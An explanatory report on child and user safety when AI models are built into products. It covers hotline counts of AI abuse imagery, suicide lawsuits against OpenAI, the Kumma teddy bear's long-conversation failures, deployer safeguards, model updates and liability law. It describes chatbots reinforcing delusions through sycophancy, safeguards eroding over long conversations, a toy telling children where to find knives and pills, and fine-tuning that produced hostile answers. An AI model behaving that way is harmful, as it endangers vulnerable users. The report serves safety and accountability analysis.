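Schools have to respond when a sexual deepfake shows a pupil. In a 2024 survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American non-profit, 15% of students knew of a sexual deepfake of somebody connected with their school. The survey predates Grok's image editor, so it shows how common the problem was beforehand and can't measure Grok's effect. A teacher who learns of such a picture has to support the pupil, contact parents, preserve evidence and decide whether to call the police. Police then have to establish whether the picture shows a real child who needs rescuing, which takes longer when a generated image looks like a photograph.

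### What hotline figures can show

The Internet Watch Foundation is a British hotline that receives reports of child sexual abuse material, assesses it and helps to get it removed. It found 3,440 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, compared with 13 in 2024. In January 2026, it also reported finding sexual images of girls aged about 11 to 13 on a dark web forum, where users said they had made the images with Grok.

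The rise in videos is too large to dismiss as a change in record-keeping, particularly since image and video generators improved so much over the same period. But the hotline can count only the videos it finds, so its total rises if analysts search new forums or get better at recognising generated videos, even when criminals make no more of them. The total can also fall if criminals move to private channels.

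In the United States, the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children received about 67,000 reports connected with generative AI in 2024 and more than a million in 2025. Bloomberg found that Amazon had sent the vast majority of the 2025 reports after scanning material it had collected to train AI models. Most of the increase therefore came from Amazon checking its training data for abuse images, which is a good safeguard. The increase does not mean that AI systems generated a million new images.

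A report also creates work for analysts, even if it doesn't help anyone find a child. If somebody had reported all of the estimated 23,000 Grok images of children, and an analyst had spent five minutes on each, the review would have taken about 1,900 hours, or roughly one person's working year. To learn how much a particular tool contributes, hotlines would need to separate generated images from real ones, remove duplicates and record which system made each image. They often can't identify the system unless the developer marks its images or keeps logs.

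### OpenAI's admission about long conversations

Unlike Grok's failures, ChatGPT's leave no public trail of images, and the clearest general evidence of them comes from OpenAI. In *Helping people when they need it most*, published in August 2025, the company wrote that its safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges and could weaken in long ones. For example, ChatGPT might suggest a suicide helpline when a user first mentioned suicidal intent, but after many more messages give an answer that broke its rules.

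Like repeated attacks, a long conversation gives a model more chances to fail. If each of 500 answers has a 0.1% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful answer is

1 − 0.999^500 ≈ 0.39, or 39%.

Now suppose that the rate rises to 1% after the first 200 answers:

1 − 0.999^200 × 0.99^300 ≈ 0.96, or 96%.

These rates are invented, but the rise has a plausible explanation. A model bases each answer on the conversation so far, including its own earlier replies. If it has spent hours agreeing that the user's neighbours are spying on him, the conversation contains far more agreement than doubt. A filter that checks one exchange at a time may miss the problem because no single message looks alarming.

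### What families allege and how OpenAI responds

OpenAI published its statement on the day the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, sued the company over his death that April. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. They also allege that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, but did not end the conversations or alert anyone.

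In its reply that November, OpenAI denied causing his death. It said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had got around its protections and broken the company's terms of use. The referrals are relevant but don't settle the matter, because OpenAI's August statement describes a chatbot that often recommends help and still sometimes gives a harmful answer.

More suits have followed. The Straits Times' *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide* (2026) reports that a Canadian woman sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* appears to cover the same case, in which the mother blames the chatbot's design. A California man with bipolar disorder says ChatGPT deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide, according to Law360's *Calif. Man Says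 ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*. In October the legal group Tech Justice Law filed three cases, one over the death of a 15-year-old.

State governments have also sued OpenAI. Florida did so in June 2026, and eight more state attorneys general followed in October, as Tech Policy Press reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. The eight accuse the company of misleadingly presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for children. They allege that it encouraged delusions and sometimes helped users with suicide or failed to discourage it. OpenAI replied that it had built strong protections for different ages and wanted to work with the states on industry-wide rules.

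These are all allegations. More than a million people who show signs of suicidal planning use ChatGPT every week, and some of them will die by suicide whatever it writes, so the number of suits can't show how often ChatGPT contributes to a death. Chat logs can establish what ChatGPT wrote to a particular person, but not what that person would have done without it. Judges and juries will have to decide how much of a contribution is enough to make OpenAI liable.

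### Whether OpenAI's changes have worked

OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, a month after the Raine family sued. In October it reported that its updated GPT-5 was more than 95% reliable in a set of long conversations chosen because they were likely to go wrong. If that is the share of whole conversations with no bad answer, it is a good result for such a hard test. But if it is the share of individual answers that were acceptable, and errors were independent, a 95% rate would give a 20-answer conversation a 64% chance of containing at least one bad answer.

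Transluce's results also suggest that newer models handle delusions better than GPT-4o did. But all of these results measure what a model writes in tests, and OpenAI has not shown that fewer users come to harm.

### Which step could have caught the ChatGPT failures

The most obvious missing step was testing the model in long conversations before release. Transluce exposed the problem in GPT-4o using simulated users, but it did this more than two years after the model's release and had better models to play the users. A small team of people could still have held long conversations with the model in 2024. Earlier tests for sycophancy might also have helped, because a chatbot that flatters people is badly suited to challenging a delusion.

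Monitoring might have helped in the Raine case in particular. If the family's figures are right, OpenAI's filters flagged the danger hundreds of times and nobody acted, so better detection would not have fixed the problem. OpenAI would have needed a rule requiring some action after repeated, high-confidence flags on one account, and staff to carry it out.

OpenAI could have acted without calling the police, which would have put the user's privacy at risk. ChatGPT could have stopped the conversation, offered to connect the user with a crisis line, or continued without the months of earlier messages that might have been weakening its safeguards. OpenAI could have tested each option on simulated users and compared how often the next answer was safe.

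## Businesses and institutions that build on someone else's model

Adam Raine used OpenAI's own app, so one company controlled both the model and the rest of the product. A child who talks to a toy or a homework app depends on at least two companies, the model's developer and the deployer that built the product.

### The teddy bear that ran on GPT-4o

Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) tested AI toys for *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, a report for the U.S. PIRG Education Fund, an American consumer group. One was Kumma, a $99 teddy bear from the Singapore company FoloToy. Kumma ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o by default, though owners could choose another model on a website.

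In short conversations, the bear mostly avoided adult subjects. When the testers asked what cocaine was, it gave a brief warning and offered to talk about something fun. But in conversations of ten minutes to an hour, Kumma described sexual practices in detail and brought up others the testers had not mentioned. It also told them where to find pills, matches and knives. For knives, it advised asking an adult for help but also suggested looking in a kitchen drawer.

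Kumma gave the detailed instructions for lighting a match after the testers had switched it to a model from Mistral. A California State Senate (2026) letter to OpenAI and the toymaker Mattel nevertheless attributed those instructions to a bear using an OpenAI model. It also described the sexual conversations as taking place with a minor, although PIRG's researchers had held them. Misidentifying the model can send a complaint to a company that cannot fix the fault.

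OpenAI suspended FoloToy within days of the report. It said that its rules against endangering or sexualising minors apply to every company using its API, and that it monitors and enforces them (Fox Business, *Watchdog group warns AI teddy bear discusses sexually explicit content, dangerous activities*). But OpenAI acted only after a consumer group had bought a bear and published the results, so its monitoring had either missed the bear's unsafe conversations or not led anyone to stop them.

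FoloToy stopped selling its AI toys and started again about a week later, after what it called a "full week of rigorous review". Landymore's *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives* reported that Kumma's model menu included two versions of OpenAI's newer GPT-5.1, but neither company confirmed that OpenAI had lifted the suspension. AFP reported that, according to FoloToy's website, the bear now used Coze, a platform from the Chinese company ByteDance. The reports could both be right if Coze was the default and GPT-5.1 an option. A parent would still have had trouble working out whose safeguards protected the child.

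PIRG tested Kumma again in 2026. According to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026), the bear now cut off inappropriate conversations, even long ones. FoloToy had changed both the model and its own safeguards, so the result doesn't show which change worked.

Another toy, Alilo's Smart AI Bunny, gave sexual advice for the second year in a row, although its maker had promised a rigorous review after the first test. Ars Technica's *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids* reports that in December 2025 OpenAI was still investigating whether Alilo was using its API.

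### Who was responsible for the bear

FoloToy chose GPT-4o for its toy, decided how to protect children from the model, and sold the toy. OpenAI trained the model, accepted FoloToy as a customer, and wrote the rules that FoloToy broke. OpenAI confirmed to Murray and colleagues that it does not allow children under 13 to use its models, yet it was selling access to companies that make toys for much younger children. OpenAI also said that its policies require deployers to keep minors safe and that it gives them tools to detect harmful content. PIRG could not establish whether deployers had to use those tools.

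In March 2026 PIRG checked how carefully developers vet new customers. Futurism reports that OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked "no substantive vetting questions" and wanted only basic details such as an email address and a credit card number. Only Anthropic asked how the testers would use its models and whether their product was for minors. The testers then built a simulated AI teddy bear on three of the platforms, in less than 15 minutes each. A company could lie on Anthropic's form, but the developer could use truthful answers to decide which customers to watch more closely.

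Shops have since started to do some of the checking. At least 28 AI toys were on sale in Britain with no evidence of safety testing, according to *UK Government, Amazon and eBay Investigate AI Chatbot Toy Bunny* (Mortimer, 2026). In late November, more than 155 child safety groups and experts asked Amazon and eBay to stop selling such toys until independent tests showed they were safe. By 3 December, Amazon was removing many of them and introducing stricter checks, according to *Amazon is pulling many AI toys from its store* (Ulanoff, 2026). This can protect future buyers, but families who already own a toy still depend on its maker and the developer.

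### Five things a deployer can do

The other toys in PIRG's first test suggest that a deployer's choices matter. Curio's talking rocket kept to clear limits even in long conversations. A robot called Miko 3 usually forgot each question before the next one, which made it less engaging but gave conversations less chance to drift towards adult subjects. Some of the difference may have come from the models. Curio lists OpenAI among the companies that may receive a child's data, but PIRG could not tell exactly which models these two toys used.

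The company behind the homework app has five main options if it doubts its supplier's safety work:

| Option | Main costs | What it cannot fix |
|---|---|---|
| Choose another model | Rewriting instructions and repeating tests | Faults that several models share |
| Add filters | Computing, delays, wrongly blocked answers | Wrong answers that contain nothing forbidden |
| Narrow the task | A less useful product | Errors within the narrower task |
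| Test its own use | Staff time and expert advice | The model's training, even when a test reveals a fault |
| Add human review | Wages, delays, less privacy | Harm that occurs before anyone reads the answer |

Choosing another model can help a great deal, since Transluce's mental health tests found a large gap between the best and worst models. But the company needs comparable test results to choose well, and a model that responds safely to users with delusions may still handle dangerous chemistry requests poorly.

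Filters have become easier to add. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) introduced ready-made policies for gpt-oss-safeguard, an open-weight model that judges text against a written policy. The first six cover graphic violence, graphic sexual content, harmful body ideals, dangerous activities, romantic or violent roleplay, and age-restricted goods. A small company can use them instead of writing its own definitions, which even experienced teams find difficult. OpenAI calls the policies a starting point and says they don't reflect all of its internal safeguards. There is no separate policy on suicide or self-harm, so the homework company would need to cover that itself.

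Safety tools protect nobody if deployers leave them off. The Center for American Progress's *To Implement AI Responsibly, Third-Party Deployments Must Require Safeguards* (2024) found that all six developers it reviewed offered such tools. It argued that developers should make them compulsory and turn them on by default. Google's adjustable filters are still off by default.

The same report suggests narrowing the task by replacing free text with menus. The homework app could let students choose a subject and a chapter, then answer only from an approved textbook. This would block most adult conversations and many dangerous experiments, but the model could still misread the textbook. Students with questions the textbook doesn't cover might go to a general chatbot instead.

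Human review soon becomes expensive. If the app gives 20,000 answers a day and a reviewer needs 30 seconds for each, the company must pay for about 167 hours of work a day, or 21 full-time reviewers. It could afford to review only a sample, or only the answers its filters flag. Reviewers would then miss a confident mistake in an answer that looks ordinary.

The economic model of developers and deployers suggests that developers may do less of this work themselves if they expect their customers to do it all.

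### What people who build on models say they do

Gao, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *AI Safety in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, studied how people handle safety when they build software on existing models. They interviewed 18 practitioners for about an hour each and surveyed another 86 online. They also sorted 874 cases from the AI Incident Database by type of failure.

Of the 18 people interviewed, 14 described testing their models for safety, but some of the tests were very basic. One team picked a few questions at random and checked whether the answers seemed safe. Seven people mentioned filtering the model's inputs or outputs, and only five mentioned studying information about the model's risks. Eight relied on their model suppliers to follow good safety practices.

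The survey helps explain why. Respondents rated from one to five how much they agreed that various things made safety work difficult. Poor documentation and staff shortages tied for the highest average, at 4.26. A lack of monitoring tools scored 4.20, and a lack of suitable tests 4.09. "There is no metric to decide if the model is safe enough," one interviewee said. Another complained that published benchmarks often had little to do with the project at hand. The homework company would have the same trouble if a document gave a model's exam scores and resistance to jailbreaks, but not how often it recommended dangerous experiments to teenagers.

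The exact ranking means little, because ten of the eleven difficulties scored between 4.00 and 4.26. Comparing the ratings with the recorded incidents is more informative. Respondents gave the lowest importance rating to irresponsible or unintended use, such as relying on a product for medical decisions it wasn't designed to support, but such use was a factor in 31% of the incidents.

The database cannot show how common each failure is, and it covers self-driving cars as well as chatbots. Respondents also said they collected users' safety complaints less often than they did anything else in the survey, and 12.8% said they never did. A company that doesn't ask for complaints may be slow to discover unintended uses of its product.

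The interviewees may have been more interested in safety than most. Gao and colleagues contacted 667 Hugging Face users, of whom 13 took part, and found the other five interviewees through their own contacts. People who download models from Hugging Face can also examine them more closely than a company that uses a model through an API. The situation among API customers could therefore be worse than the interviews suggest.

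### When the developer changes the model

A model may change after a deployer has carefully tested the product built on it. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and found that the share of programming answers that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the newer version added formatting marks around the code. A product that sent the code straight to another program would have stopped working, even though a person could easily delete the marks.

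GPT-4 also answered only 5% of a set of sensitive questions in June, down from 21% in March. OpenAI may have considered this an improvement in safety, but a deployer whose product relied on some of those answers would have faced unexpected refusals. Both versions are very old, so these figures don't describe current models, but the difficulty remains. 83% of Gao's respondents agreed that monitoring and maintaining a model was a challenge.

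An update can also break the deployer's safety tests. Suppose the homework company searches the model's answers for "ask an adult" to check whether it refuses dangerous requests. A new version might decline by suggesting a safer experiment instead, and the test would wrongly count this as a failure. Passing an unsafe answer is more dangerous. Kumma's answer about knives would have passed because it mentioned asking an adult, even though it also gave places to look for them.

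The company could have people read the answers instead. If it has 2,000 test questions and each answer takes a minute to check, every new version of the model will require about 33 hours of reading before anyone starts to fix what has changed.

Developers often let customers stay on a fixed version of a model until the developer retires it. This gives deployers time to test the next version, but it delays safety fixes. Customers can also lose a model with little warning, as they did when Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A deployer can prepare by keeping a second model tested and ready, although this roughly doubles the testing.

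People who use the product may not know that it has changed. Pendley (2026) warns in *Leave the AI teddy bear in the cart this Black Friday* that a bear bought in November may behave differently by February. PIRG's good result for Kumma in 2026 therefore helps parents only as long as FoloToy keeps a similar model and similar safeguards.

### Weakening a model by accident

Some deployers fine-tune the model by training it further on their own material. Williams and colleagues warn that this can weaken the model's safeguards, even when the material is harmless.

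Suppose the homework company fine-tunes its model on 10,000 textbook questions with good answers. Every example rewards the model for answering, so the training may make it more willing to answer in general, including when a student asks about a dangerous experiment. In Gao's survey, 97% of respondents considered it very or extremely important to check the content of fine-tuning data. Gao's interviewees worried about biased, inappropriate or private material. A chemistry textbook would pass a check for such material, but training on it could still weaken the model's refusals.

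Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of computer code with undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to programming. Models trained on secure code did not behave this way. A company could accidentally include a few flawed examples in its own training data, but the effect would probably be weaker than in the experiment, where every example was flawed.

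Deployers can reduce the risk by mixing examples of appropriate refusals into their training data. They should also run the same safety tests on the original and fine-tuned models, because the original's good results may not hold after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning does not alter filters outside the model, so these continue to work. The homework company might not need fine-tuning if it can give the model the relevant textbook page along with each question.

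Developers can help by limiting how customers modify their models. Williams and colleagues favour making this a legal duty, alongside voluntary guidance for developers and the companies that modify their models. They warn, however, that the duty could lead developers to block useful changes as well as dangerous ones.

### What a school can check

A school that buys the homework app knows even less about the model than the app's makers do. The Department for Education's *Generative AI* (2026) sets standards for AI products in schools and colleges in England. Some of these standards concern companies further up the supply chain, but the supplier that deals with the school is responsible for assuring that those companies meet them, so the homework company would have to do this for OpenAI.

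A teacher with a test account could check parts of several standards:

| What the product should do | What the school can try | What it has to ask the supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Keep filters working throughout a conversation | A long conversation on a sensitive subject | How often the filters fail in wider use |
| Catch misspellings and other languages | Languages that its pupils speak | Results for languages no teacher knows |
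| Alert staff to possible dangers | Trigger an alert and see who receives it | How many real dangers the system misses |
| Resist jailbreaks | A few widely known tricks | Results against expert attackers |
| Test new versions and models before release | Nothing directly | Dated results for the current version |

The first standard addresses the weakness PIRG found in Kumma, whose limits failed mainly in longer conversations. Others concern teaching, such as the standard that a product should normally start with hints and show a full solution only after the student has made a genuine attempt. A teacher could check whether a product does this in a few minutes.

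Rare failures are much harder to find. If a school holds 100 realistic test conversations and sees no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3%. If 1,000 pupils each have 20 conversations a week, that would mean up to 600 failures a week. Thirty schools that use the same product could run 100 different conversations each and share the results. If none of the 3,000 conversations failed, the upper limit would fall to 0.1%, or 20 failures a week at each school. The schools would need to repeat the tests after a significant update.

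The standards require filters to work "effectively and reliably" but set no maximum failure rate, so a supplier and a school could disagree about whether a product passes. They also give schools more work, because the product has to send high-risk alerts to the member of staff responsible for protecting pupils, who must then find the real dangers among the false alarms. Staff also have to read the product's reports, which the department asks suppliers to keep understandable and not too burdensome.

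British online safety law does not close all of these gaps. The department says the Online Safety Act covers generative AI services that let users share content with each other or search live websites. A homework app that does neither may fall outside the Act, and the school would then depend more on the standards and on its contract with the supplier.

### Who pays when the model fails

Developers' rules put much of the responsibility on deployers. OpenAI told Ars Technica that companies using its technology to make products for children must get parental consent and follow relevant child protection, safety and privacy laws. OpenAI can end access for deployers that break the rules, which may protect future users but does not compensate anyone already harmed.

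People who are harmed usually turn first to the company they dealt with. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay a customer about C$800 after the chatbot on its website gave him wrong information about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

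The contract between a deployer and a developer largely determines whether the deployer can recover such costs. Suppose the homework company pays a developer $60,000 a year, and the contract limits the developer's liability to one year's fees. If a court orders the company to pay an injured student $2 million, the company or its insurer would have to cover at least $1.94 million, even if the model caused the whole problem. A large customer might negotiate a higher limit, but a small one will probably have to accept the standard terms.

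A deployer also cannot expect to escape blame by arguing that AI is unpredictable. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz warns in *When an AI Teddy Bear Crosses the Line* that regulators will compare a company's safety claims with how its product behaves, and will treat harmful drift as foreseeable. American politicians have pressured both deployers and model developers. In March 2026 two senators asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate Mattel and other toymakers, according to the Office of Senator Tammy Duckworth's *Duckworth, Gillibrand Demand Trump Administration Protect Our Children* (2026). The California letter about Kumma questioned both OpenAI and Mattel.

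The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states had to put into national law by 9 December 2026, gives injured people another way to seek compensation. It treats software as a product. A person injured by a defective product can claim against its manufacturer and against the maker of a defective component that caused the fault. The companies cannot remove this right through a contract between themselves. A child injured by following a toy's advice might therefore have a claim against the model's developer as well as the toymaker, but the family would still have to link the injury to a defect.

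That could be difficult with a product like Kumma, whose owners could switch between models from different companies. Fairplay's *100 experts and organizations urge transparency from AI toy companies* (2026) reports complaints that buyers get little information from toymakers or AI companies about how these toys work. Deployers could make such disputes easier to settle by recording which model and version gave each answer and what instructions it had. They would need to protect those records, which may contain children's conversations.

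If only the deployer is liable, a small toymaker may go bankrupt before it can compensate a family harmed by its product. Making the developer liable too would give the family a better chance of payment. It would also give developers a reason to ask new customers for more than an email address and a credit card number, though they might turn away small companies with harmless products.
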